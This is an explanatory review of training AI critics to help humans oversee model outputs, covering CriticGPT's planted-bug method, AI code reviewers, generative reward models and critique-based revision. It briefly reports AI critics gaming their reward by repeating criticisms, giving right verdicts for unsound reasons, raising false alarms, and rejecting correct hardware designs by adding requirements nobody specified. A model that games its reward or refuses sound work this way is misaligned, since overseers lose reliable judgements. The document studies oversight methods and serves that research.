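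OpenAI now uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer commented on 36% of code changes written entirely by the company's Codex agent, and that 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. The reviewer found many known serious faults using a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. But when the researchers reduced its computation further, it lost accuracy faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test included only faults that earlier reviews had found, so it can't measure how many faults the model misses both when writing code and when reviewing it.

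### From comparing answers to finding faults

Saunders and colleagues first gave raters critiques to help them choose the better of two answers, and only later decided to have raters list faults, according to an appendix to their paper. To measure accuracy in these comparisons, they treated the combined verdict of five unassisted people as correct and tested whether critiques brought a single rater closer to it.

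Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and could have been chance. Raters made comparisons faster with help. Detecting a gain in accuracy would have required much more labelling, so the researchers switched to fault-finding, where they expected the effect to be easier to measure.

The study shows that raters find more faults with a model's help, but it doesn't show that critic-assisted preference labels pick the better answer more often. A newly discovered fault changes a preference label only if it changes which answer the rater thinks is better. If critiques lowered the ratings of both answers by 0.7 points, the average drop for the model's summaries, every label would stay the same. To benefit from a critic, developers may therefore need to record the faults that raters confirm as well as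 the answer they choose.

The comparison experiment may also have underestimated the critic. If all five unassisted people missed a serious flaw, a rater who found it with the critic's help and changed their choice would count as wrong. Yet catching flaws that most people miss is the main reason to use a critic. A fairer test would use answers whose flaws the researchers know in advance, as later experiments on assisted accuracy have done.

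Another result from the study casts some doubt on whether critiques are easier to judge than answers. When contractors compared two critiques, they agreed with each other about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared two answers. Many of the critiques concerned matters of taste, such as whether a summary should have included a detail. There may be no evidence that could settle such a question.

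Saunders and colleagues also tested critiques without a human check. They gave the model pairs of honest and misleading summaries, had it write critiques of each, and used its own score for the most helpful critique to decide which summary was worse. Generating more critiques improved its choices, but they were never as good as when it estimated directly how likely each summary was to be flawed. The researchers suspected that the helpfulness score favoured nitpicks over severe faults. A person who reads several critiques can ignore the nitpicks, so critiques can help a rater before they are reliable enough to produce labels on their own.

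## How a critic is trained on planted errors

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate critiques written by contractors. Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, its critic for computer code, on people's ratings of critiques instead. This is RLHF with critiques in place of answers. But a rater who overlooks a bug may also fail to see which critique is right.

McAleese and colleagues avoided this problem by paying contractors to plant errors, a method they call tampering. A contractor added a bug to a program that ChatGPT had written, recorded the bug, and then rated critiques of the altered program. The researchers give four reasons for doing this rather than only collecting ratings of critiques of ordinary answers.

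Ratings of critiques depend partly on style. A rater who can't tell which critique is right may pick the one that reads better, which makes a fluent critic look more accurate than it is. If a program has a planted bug, the rater can check whether each critique mentions it, and the answer is fairly clear.

Critiques also make obscure claims that contractors may be unable to check, for example about how a little-used library handles errors. Contractors who planted a bug can recognize a correct description of it, but they are no better at checking the critique's other claims.

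Raters can't tell that a critique missed a fault unless they know about the fault. Someone who has planted a bug knows at least one fault that a complete critique must mention.

Many ordinary answers have no severe flaw, so critiques of them don't show whether a critic can find one. A program with a planted bug always has at least one known bug to find. The most severe flaws can be very rare. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that a security reviewer scanned more than 1.2 million commits (saved changes to code) in 30 days and produced 792 critical findings, or about one per 1,500 commits. At fifty minutes per commit, a person would need around 1,260 hours to review enough commits to expect one critical finding.

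An existing collection of bugs would also have supplied known errors, but its programs would have looked less like the ones ChatGPT writes.

### From a planted bug to a trained critic

In the paper's example, ChatGPT writes a Python function that makes a list of n separate empty lists. The contractor changes one line to `[[]] * n`. The new version prints the same result, but all n entries are now the same inner list, so adding an item to one adds it to all. The contractor then describes the problem as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.

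Next, the contractor checks that the bug is subtle by running a critic on the program three times. If the critic finds the bug all three times, the contractor tries a trickier one. A bug that the critic finds with probability p on each try passes this test with probability 1 − p³. A bug found 95% of the time passes only 14% of the time, while one found half the time passes 88% of the time. The test removes most easy bugs but keeps many that the critic sometimes finds. These are useful for training because raters can compare critiques that mention the bug with critiques that don't.

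McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce the rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both critics and the research team. They twice updated the critic that contractors tested against, so many bugs were hard for ChatGPT and many others were hard for an early CriticGPT. To check whether the editing had left obvious traces, they also trained models to tell tampered programs from untouched ones, and small models struggled.

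The contractor then rates four critiques of the tampered program side by side. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth consists of the contractor's own bug descriptions. For each critique, the contractor answers these questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Did it point out the planted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Does it contain at least one nitpick?
- Does it contain at least one false alarm?
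- How concise is it?
- How good is it overall, compared with the others?

The form doesn't show who wrote each critique, but contractors could presumably recognize their own words. They typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did, though they occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful or more complete.

The paper's token counts (a token is a word or part of a word) imply that the data covered about 7,300 tampered programs and 5,700 unaltered ones, with about 52,000 critiques in total. The paper calls the tampered share of the training data a "large majority", which these counts don't quite support.

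The reward model learned from the overall ratings, not from the answers about the planted bug, so the bug affected training only by influencing how raters judged a critique as a whole. Raters had instructions to favour accurate, comprehensive, concise critiques without nitpicks, which gave a critique that named the bug a clear advantage. But a rater could still prefer a well-written critique that missed it, so planting bugs reduces the influence of style without removing it.

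The last stage was ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model scoring the critiques. CriticGPT started from the same GPT-4-family model as the version of ChatGPT in the study, and its later training used less computation than ChatGPT's.

### Searching for a fuller critique

Training alone produced a cautious critic, whose comments were more often right but which left out more faults. The researchers therefore added a search step that runs each time CriticGPT reviews a program. Each comment in a critique follows a highlight, which is a passage quoted from the program. The search works as follows:

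1. Force the critic to start by quoting a passage, and have it continue in four different ways.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Force each of these two to quote another passage and continue in four ways, which gives eight new critiques. Keep the best two.
4. Repeat step 3 twice more, so that there are four rounds in all.

This produces 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28 candidates, four from the opening round and eight from each of the next three. Without the forcing, the critic might stop after one or two comments. The search then picks the candidate with the highest value of

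reward model's score + bonus × number of highlights

Suppose one critique has a reward of 1.2 and two highlights, and another has a reward of 0.9 and four. With a bonus of 0.1 per highlight, the first scores higher, 1.4 to 1.3, but with a bonus of 0.2 the second does, 1.7 to 1.6. The researchers tried four bonus sizes, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four or five highlights, and used the four-highlight version for most of their results. A developer can change the bonus without retraining the critic.

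### What the 2024 experiments found

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on two sets of programs. One contained planted bugs held out of the training data. The other contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced on its own and a rater had already described. For comparison, contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers wrote critiques. They reported a median of five years' Python experience and could run the code and look things up. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing where they came from.

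| Critiques compared, on natural bugs | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The paper's margins of error are two to three points either way at a 69% confidence level. At the usual 95%, they would be about twice as wide, and all three results would still be clearly above 50%. On planted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. This larger advantage is unsurprising, since CriticGPT had trained mainly on such bugs.

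These percentages measure whose critique another contractor preferred, not whose verdict on the program was correct. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) obscures this distinction by saying that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". In a separate experiment that asked contractors to pick the correct program from a pair, critiques from an early model did not significantly help.

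People using CriticGPT also did no better against unaided people than CriticGPT did alone (60.4% versus 62.8%). McAleese and colleagues attribute the unaided contractors' poor results mainly to how few comments they wrote, less to gaps in their knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries, and least to the difficulty of the bugs. Much of the critic's advantage may therefore come from thoroughness, which would fit the earlier finding that critiques made up for raters' lapses of attention.

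Training a critic helped it catch planted bugs about as much as using a much larger model would. The researchers trained critics of many sizes and measured how often each missed a planted bug. Extending the trend for ChatGPT, which they call a naive extrapolation, suggested that it would need around 30 times more pretraining compute (the computation spent on a model's initial, general training) to match CriticGPT without the search. This result doesn't carry over to natural bugs, where CriticGPT without the search could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT.

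The planted bugs seem to have been essential. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did far worse on both planted and natural bugs, although GPT-4 rather than people graded this comparison. McAleese and colleagues suspect the cause was disagreement among raters, which would have given the reward model less consistent ratings to learn from.

When two contractors compared the same pair of critiques of ordinary, low-rated ChatGPT code, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed considerably more when the code contained a planted bug and came with a written description of it. On the rating form, they agreed most about whether a critique had caught the reference bug, and less about whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or raised a false alarm.

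However, raters can agree and still be wrong. They all look for the planted bug given in the same written description, so they may all mark down a critique that misses it but finds another real bug. Raters also agreed less about false alarms, so the paper's false-alarm rates are less certain than its figures for bugs caught.

Saunders and colleagues had found that models could sometimes detect a bad summary without being able to explain what was wrong with it. McAleese and colleagues also found the opposite with planted bugs. They had trained models to recognize tampering, and in the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. They concluded that training a model to give a yes-or-no verdict was not a reliable way to test its knowledge.

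### More bugs found, more false alarms

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention any given bug, but also more likely to contain a false alarm, so recall tends to rise as precision falls. The researchers also found that models that invented more bugs caught more real ones.

In code with natural bugs, people working alone raised few false alarms but missed many of the bugs. ChatGPT missed fewer but raised many more nitpicks and false alarms. Changing the size of the bonus for highlights made CriticGPT's critiques more cautious or more complete. At the same level of completeness, people working with CriticGPT wrote critiques with fewer nitpicks and false alarms than CriticGPT alone.

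Contractors often removed comments from the critic's pre-filled critique and less often added their own, so the final critique was about as comprehensive as the original and more precise. They didn't remove every invented problem, though, and their critiques still contained more false alarms than critiques by people working alone. OpenAI acknowledged that raters sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing an invented problem.

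Nobody knows which balance is best for training. McAleese and colleagues write that the ideal experiment would be to run RLHF separately at each setting and compare the resulting models, but that this would be prohibitively expensive.

The right balance also depends on how many programs have bugs. Suppose a critic reports a severe fault in 80% of the programs that have one and in 10% of those that don't. If half of all programs have a severe fault, 89% of its reports are correct. If one in a hundred does, only about 7% are correct, because the false alarms come from a much larger group. That is well below the 21% needed to make comments worth reading in the earlier example. Both of CriticGPT's main test sets consisted entirely of programs with known bugs, so they don't measure how often it would report a problem in a program that has none.

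*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured how often 12 language models made mistakes when reviewing hardware designs written in the language Verilog. The test had 114 pairs, each with a correct and a faulty version of a design, and a model saw only one version at a time. Across all the models, reviewers missed 59 of 1,368 faulty designs (4%) and rejected 325 of 1,368 correct ones (24%). Some of these wrong rejections happened because the models added requirements that weren't in the specification or misapplied Verilog's rules.

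The models' error rates varied widely. GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of the correct designs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected fewer than 2% and missed fewer than 4% of the faulty ones. A critic can therefore find most bugs without raising many false alarms, at least in short designs like these. Asking GPT-4.1 to trace the logic and give its reasons before its verdict raised its accuracy from 70% to 86%. Taking a majority vote over five answers from the same model didn't help any of the three models on which Mahmud tried it, because they nearly always gave the same answer all five times.

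The same study supports OpenAI's choice to ask raters whether a critique named the particular bug. Llama 3.3 70B marked 74% of the faulty designs as faulty but identified the actual defect in only 41%. Scoring only its verdicts would have credited it with finding many defects it had missed.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

McAleese and colleagues list the difference between planted and natural bugs among the main limitations of their work. The planted bugs in their tests were more severe and harder for people to find. The natural bugs were easier to find partly because the researchers chose only ones that a rater had already caught. Neither set includes natural bugs that the original rater missed, which are the ones developers most need a critic to find. The researchers came closer to testing CriticGPT on such bugs when they used it to re-examine answers that a rater had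 called "flawless".

A critic can also learn to focus on the kinds of bugs that people tend to plant. Compared with ChatGPT, CriticGPT without the search did relatively better on planted bugs than on natural ones. According to the paper, it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Comments on those errors would seldom have helped a critique win during training. The search recovered some of the loss by making critiques longer.

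How hard planted errors are to find depends on who or what plants them. Mahmud compared real bugs, most of which a language model had made while trying to write correct code, with automatic mutations that changed a single operator. On the same 42 designs, the 12 reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 mutations. Contractors who have to get a bug past a critic produce much subtler errors than these mutations, so the result is more a reason to avoid simple automatic mutations than to avoid planted errors like OpenAI's.

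*BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compared deliberate bugs with accidental ones. The researchers told a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 either to break an existing program on purpose or to add a feature, and kept the cases where the program then failed its tests.

| | Deliberate bugs | Accidental bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Average files changed | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Average net lines added | 12 | 416 |
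| Fixed by Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| Fixed by GPT-5 | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| Fixed by GPT-4o | 13.4% | 18.5% |

The accidental bugs were harder for the two stronger models to fix, though not for GPT-4o. They were also closer in type to the bugs in real software projects. Most of the deliberate bugs were errors either in tracking a program's state or in copying or sharing data. The `[[]] * n` bug from OpenAI's illustration is of the second kind. Sonwane and colleagues trained agents to fix bugs, not to write critiques, but their results suggest that asking for a bug tends to produce a narrow range of bugs, each confined to one place.

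McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to insert the errors, hoping that these would be closer to the errors models naturally make. Later work shows that this is difficult. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a model inserted errors into mathematical solutions, the errors tended to be too simple, such as misunderstanding a basic property of absolute values or using the wrong price range.

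Training on planted errors may fail even when the errors are realistic. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) used a program to insert mistakes into worked multiplications. The program could reproduce nearly all of the calculation errors that the model made by itself, but training on them did not teach the model to correct its own mistakes. This is less worrying for a separate critic, because models are better at correcting errors that appear to come from someone else.

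OpenAI's programs were also short. The tampered answers averaged about 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words, and 95% were under about 660 tokens. A critic could point to each fault in one place. In a long report, a conclusion may be wrong because of an assumption twenty pages earlier, and a critic trained to comment on single passages may not connect the two. McAleese and colleagues didn't study faults of this kind or programs spread over several files.

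The CriticGPT researchers did not train a model on labels from raters who had CriticGPT's help. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better labels and so to a better model, but they note that this could fail because a critic can introduce consistent biases of its own. If it never mentions some type of error and raters come to depend on it, thousands of raters will all overlook that type of error.

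### Trained critics and code reviewers since 2024

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it said it was starting to use similar models in its labelling process. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues described the company's newer code reviewer. They write that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice", since it was designed for simpler tasks. The new reviewer can read all of a project's code and run it. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

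OpenAI chose precision over recall for this reviewer because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. It chose recall over precision for the automatic checks it uses in training coding models, where Trębacz and colleagues consider many false alarms acceptable if the checks catch as many mistakes as possible. These checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real code often has to guess what the developer wanted. Using one critic for both jobs could make it worse at each.

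Real code changes don't come with a planted bug and a description of it, so OpenAI needed another way to judge the reviewer's comments. Trębacz and colleagues report that even the very experienced software engineers it hired found it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. The company therefore also tracks how often authors change their code after a comment, which they do for 52.7% of comments. An author may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one, so this rate isn't a measure of precision. But OpenAI can collect it at a large scale, since by October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) a day from outside the company.

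Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents look for bugs in parallel and others try to verify each bug to filter out false alarms. The remaining bugs are listed in order of severity. An average review takes around 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The share of Anthropic's own pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. The true rate of false alarms is probably higher, since engineers can ignore a comment they disagree with instead of marking it incorrect.

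When the system launched in March 2026, it left approval to people. By October, the team behind Anthropic's coding product was using a classifier to judge how risky each change was and decide whether it needed approval from two people, one or none (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). Unresolved findings from the AI reviewers block a change. Between June and September, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the process also includes automated tests and gradual releases, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the critics.

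Other companies are making similar changes. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey.

Researchers now often train code critics with automatic tests instead of the planted bugs OpenAI used. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains a critic alongside the model that writes the code. The critic predicts whether each program will pass its tests and adds a short diagnosis. The coding model learns from the critic only when the critic's predictions match the actual results. Across eight benchmarks, this worked better than training on the test results alone. *Critique-Coder* (2025) bases the reward for a critique on whether it judges a program correctly. Mixing this training with practice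 at writing code raised a small model's score on a coding benchmark by 2.4 points compared with coding practice alone, but training only on critiques did worse than coding practice alone.

A stronger model can also replace the contractors. The small critics in *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) learned from critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. They comment on a coding agent's work every five or ten steps, pointing out errors and suggesting a strategy. They raised the results of six agents on a benchmark of real software problems by 5.6% to 16.0%. But a critic trained this way may also miss the errors that the stronger model misses, and no one has recorded in advance which errors it should find.

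None of this helps much with a legal memo or a research report, because there is no test to run. McAleese and colleagues chose planted errors with such work in mind, even though they tried the method on code. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) extends a similar approach beyond programming. It contains flawed solutions and experts' notes on what is wrong with each. For one set of difficult science questions, models drafted many of the flaws, and experts reviewed them and rewrote some.

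## The case for letting the critic do the labelling

If a critic finds more faults than the rater it assists, the rater may add little. The third position is therefore to let the critic judge the answer as well as critique it, while people set the standards and audit a sample of the results. OpenAI's experiments with code give this some support. Compared with unaided people, people using CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone, though they raised fewer false alarms.

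Letting the critic do the labelling is a smaller change than it sounds, because in RLHF a reward model already scores most of the answers. Under the proposal, the reward model would also give its reasons, and an AI would supply some or all of the reward model's training labels. If an ordinary reward model scores one legal memo 1.3 and another 0.8, an auditor can't tell why. If the reward model has written that the second memo cites a repealed statute, the auditor can look up the statute. Auditors could also concentrate on the cases where the critic's confidence is lowest.

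### From AI preference labels to written verdicts

In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced human labellers with a model. Wu's survey of reward models, *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), treats it as a leading example of reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Developers still train an ordinary reward model on the AI's labels, which cost much less than human ones but, like them, come without reasons.

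A generative reward model adds the reasons, in the assessment it writes before its verdict. The usual way to train one needs only preference labels. In the experiments of Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the model writes eight assessments of the same pair. Each earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. Training then compares each reward with the others in the group:

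advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose five of the eight verdicts match the label. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so the five matching assessments get an advantage of about +0.77 and the other three get −1.29. Training makes every word in the five matching assessments more likely and every word in the other three less likely. If all eight verdicts match, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair.

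Only the verdict therefore has its own training signal, so training makes a false statement in the written assessment more likely whenever the verdict after it is right.

### Early evidence that critiques help

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, ran an early test with models that are now long out of date. They trained reward models on 5,000 human preference labels, with and without critiques. In the version with critiques, a language model wrote a short critique of each answer, and the reward model read the answer and the critique before giving a score. The reward models generated no text themselves, so the method falls between an ordinary reward model and a generative one.

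The table gives their accuracy on 1,431 pairs of answers to coding and reasoning problems, where guessing would give 50%.

| Starting model | No critiques | Critiques by Llama 2 7B Chat | Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.5% | 43.1% | 75.0% |
| Command 35B | 71.8% | 73.9% | 85.3% |
| Command R 35B, already trained on preferences | 90.3% | 74.5% | 87.1% |

Good critiques helped the first two models a lot, but poor ones could do harm. Command R, which had already learned from many preference labels, mostly did better without critiques. The exception was a set of trick questions, where critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised Command R's accuracy from 73.9% to 82.5%.

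Critiques helped most when labels were scarce. With 200,000 labelled pairs, reward models did about equally well with and without critiques by Command R+, a mid-range model. But reward models trained on 5,000 pairs with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo did better than those trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good critique can be worth about 40 labelled pairs.

Some of that value may have come from GPT-4 Turbo knowing the right answers, but writing a critique also seems to help a model use what it knows. When Command R+ scored answers out of ten without explanation, it gave the better answer the higher score in only 7% of the reasoning pairs, with ties counting as failures. When it wrote a critique first, the figure rose to 37%. Ye and colleagues tested the reward models but didn't use them to train a language model.

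### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

The main objection to letting a critic do the labelling is that it can pick the preferred answer for a bad reason. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. One attributes the revolution mainly to Louis XVI's weakness as a leader, which a human critic marks as inaccurate. The generative reward model rates both answers as factually correct and chooses the other one for its better structure. Its choice matches the label, so training would reward it. If the inaccurate answer to the next question has the better structure, the model will pick the wrong one by the same reasoning.

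A critic that guesses is right half the time, because there are only two possible verdicts. Wang and colleagues measured how often correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, using HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people explain their preferences in writing. They counted a model's critique as flawed if its main points overlapped too little with those of the human critique. By this measure, flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a small specialized reward model. On mathematics problems, by contrast, correct answers very rarely came with invalid reasoning.

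Low overlap doesn't prove that a critique is wrong, since it might name a real fault that the person didn't mention. But the result means that a critic's agreement with human preferences is little evidence that its reasons are sound. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) found that AI judges' verdicts can follow length and other surface features, and a critic that picks an answer for its length can still give a plausible reason. An auditor won't notice this by checking only the verdicts, and may be misled by trusting the reasons.

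### Using human critiques as the standard

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba wanted to reward critics for good reasons as well as right verdicts, so they needed an automatic way to recognize a good critique. They tested several methods on 49 critiques that they had checked by hand. GPT-5 mini agreed with them 49% of the time, about chance, when asked directly whether each critique was correct, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. The same change raised the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement from 73% to 92%. With only 49 cases, these figures could easily be off by ten points, but they suggest that developers shouldn't rely on one AI to audit another's critiques without some human reference.

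The comparison uses an overlap score called F1, which combines precision and recall. If a model's critique makes *a* claims, the human critique makes *h* points, and M of them match, then

F1 = 2M / (a + h)

Suppose the model's critique contains six claims, the person's contains five, and three match. Precision is 3/6, recall is 3/5, and F1 is 6/11, or about 0.55. An assessment with the right verdict scores 1 point, plus a bonus if its F1 is above 0.5, so this one gets the bonus if its verdict is right. An assessment with the wrong verdict scores 0, however good its critique.

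If the model adds a seventh claim, about a real fault that the person missed, F1 falls to 6/12, or 0.5, and the bonus disappears. The argument for letting critics label answers is that they find more faults than people do, but this score counts anything beyond the human critique as a mistake, so it can teach a critic to match people but not to outdo them. OpenAI's planted errors have a similar limit.

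Rewarding recall alone would avoid penalizing the extra claim, but when Wang and colleagues tried it, the model learned to make too many claims and did worse on benchmarks. Even with F1, models that trained for long enough began repeating the same criticism, which raised their scores. The researchers then instructed the model calculating the overlap to check for repetition.

Human critiques are expensive, and only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had one. For the rest, a second model predicted the reward. It learned from the pairs with human critiques and kept learning during training, since the critic's writing changed as it improved. Giving this reward only for pairs with human critiques worked worse than not using it.

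Across seven benchmarks, the bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter critic's average accuracy from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports 64.8%, but that average leaves out one benchmark. The critic's language also became more specific, with more words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" and less general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear".

### Turning human critiques into key points

*EnGRICH*, from October 2026, uses human critiques differently. One model learns from them to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should make. Another checks the critic's assessment and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If *m* points match, *u* are missing and *e* are incorrect, the score is

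2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With five key points, a critique that gets three right, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it had omitted the misstated point instead, it would have scored 6/8, or 0.75, so a misstatement lowers the score more than an omission does. Claims about anything outside the list don't affect the score, so a critic isn't penalised for reporting a real fault there or for raising a false alarm.

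The key points also help when every assessment of a pair has the wrong verdict, which would normally make the pair useless for training the critic. The critic revises one of the assessments after being shown which points it missed or misstated, but not the right verdict. If the revised assessment favours the preferred answer, it is added to the training data.

The study trained critics on 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of which had human critiques, and compared several methods on seven benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy.

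| Training method | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Reward for correct verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH scored about three points higher than training that rewards only verdicts. Wang and colleagues' method scored about the same as verdict-only training, which casts doubt on its earlier gain, although this test used different base models and less data.

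The critiques improved too. With a reward for matching key points, 17.1% of the Gemma critic's correct verdicts came with an unreliable critique, compared with 25.8% without it. On a different measure of overlap with human critiques, however, the critic scored only 19.4 out of 100 with the reward and 15.0 without it. The measured share of correct verdicts backed by sound reasons evidently depends on how strictly the critic's points must match a person's.

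Besides the human critiques, the gains depended on continuing to train the model that lists key points while the critic was being trained. When the researchers froze that model before training the critic, the Gemma critic's average fell to 66.7%, slightly below verdict-only training. On the 48,000 pairs without human critiques, the model learns to write lists that give higher scores to assessments with the right verdict. Its standard for judging reasons therefore still comes partly from preference labels, including any mistakes in them.

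People keep an important role in both methods, because their critiques define what counts as a good reason. EnGRICH's critics improved steadily as the number of human critiques rose from none to 12,000. But Wang and colleagues caution that critiques from one population may not suit another with different preferences, so for questions of taste or values, who writes the critiques may matter as much as who votes.

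### Whether better critics train better models

A more accurate critic is useful for training only if the models that learn from it improve. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model for 100 steps with their critic as the reward model, and trained another copy with a critic that had learned from verdicts alone. Four AI judges then compared the two models' answers to difficult chat prompts. On average, the model trained with Wang and colleagues' critic won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%. Its answers were also shorter, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result. The margin varied widely between judges. It was 23 percentage points with Gemini 3 Pro and less than six with two of the others.

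The EnGRICH researchers ran a similar test with Qwen3 4B Instruct, again for 100 steps. IFEval checks whether answers follow instructions that a program can verify, and the other two benchmarks use AI judges.

| Critic used as the reward model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
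| Wang and colleagues' method | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

The EnGRICH critic produced the best model on all three benchmarks, including the one that doesn't rely on an AI judge. The verdict-only critic made the model slightly worse at following instructions. On Arena-Hard, however, the verdict-only critic's gain over the untrained model was larger than EnGRICH's further gain over the verdict-only critic, so most of the improvement there didn't require better critiques.

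### Critics that help a model revise

Critiques can also improve answers through revision. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics for mathematics. One model solves a problem, the critic judges whether the solution is right and suggests changes, and the first model revises its answer.

An obvious way to train a critic is to reward it when the revised answer is correct. With this reward alone, critics became too cautious and left many errors uncorrected. A larger reward for fixing wrong answers made critics more likely to lead the model to change answers that had been right. Xi and colleagues therefore trained critics in two stages. In the first, the critic earned a reward only for judging correctly whether the original answer was right. In the second, it also earned one when the revised answer was correct.

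The results below are for Qwen2.5 7B on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

| Critic | Final answers correct | Critic's judgments correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | n/a |
| Trained to imitate example critiques | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| CTRL, an earlier method that rewards only the revised answer | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% |

Revision takes extra computation, so a fair comparison should allow the model without a critic more attempts. Xi and colleagues trained the answering model directly on whether its answers were correct. It solved 49.8% of the problems, and taking a majority vote over twelve of its answers raised this to 56.8%, still less than with one round of critique and revision. The gains from critique were smaller for stronger models. A 7-billion-parameter critic raised the accuracy of a model ten times its size from 79.1% to only 80.3% on a smaller set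 of MATH problems.

In these experiments, Xi and colleagues trained the critic but kept the answering model fixed. The answering model didn't learn from the critiques, so its performance would return to its original level without the critic.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, tried to make the improvement last. Their method, on-policy critique distillation, trains a strong model with critiques from a weaker one:

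1. The strong model answers each question eight times, and the weak model critiques each answer.
2. The strong model revises each answer. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique itself is relevant and useful.
3. For each critique they keep, they go through the original answer word by word and calculate which next words the strong model considers likely, both with the critique in view and without it.
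4. Training moves the predictions made without the critique towards those made with it.

The process then repeats with new answers, so the critiques address the model's mistakes as they change. Eventually, the model should answer as if it had seen a helpful critique.

With critiques from a model about a quarter of its size, Phi-4 14B improved from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval. Qwen3 4B improved from 38.2% to 42.7% on 121 difficult science questions. These are the best scores during training, and the researchers picked them using the same test questions. At the end of training, the IFEval gain remained, but the science score had fallen to 39.3%.

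The training experiments compare the method only with the untrained model. Jin and colleagues need correct answers to filter the critiques, and a developer who has those answers could train on them directly. The study doesn't test whether critiques add anything beyond that training.

An earlier part of the study also raises the possibility that much of the benefit came from a second try rather than from the critiques. Without any training, Phi-4 made sixteen attempts at each IFEval task, and 77.8% of tasks had at least one successful attempt. When it revised its answers using the weak model's critiques, the figure rose to 90.8%. But it was still 88.0% when the researchers deliberately reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. The study did not test Phi-4 revising its answers without a critique, which would have settled the matter.

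### From checkable answers to long reports

In mathematics, an answer key shows whether the critic judged the original solution correctly and whether its advice led to a better one. A legal memo has no answer key, so another model's judgement usually takes its place. For news summaries, Xi and colleagues used a reward model both to train the critic and to score the results. The average score rose from 19.7 without a critic to 19.9 with an untrained critic and 20.8 with a trained one. The critic learned to raise that reward model's scores, but nobody checked whether readers would have found the summaries better.

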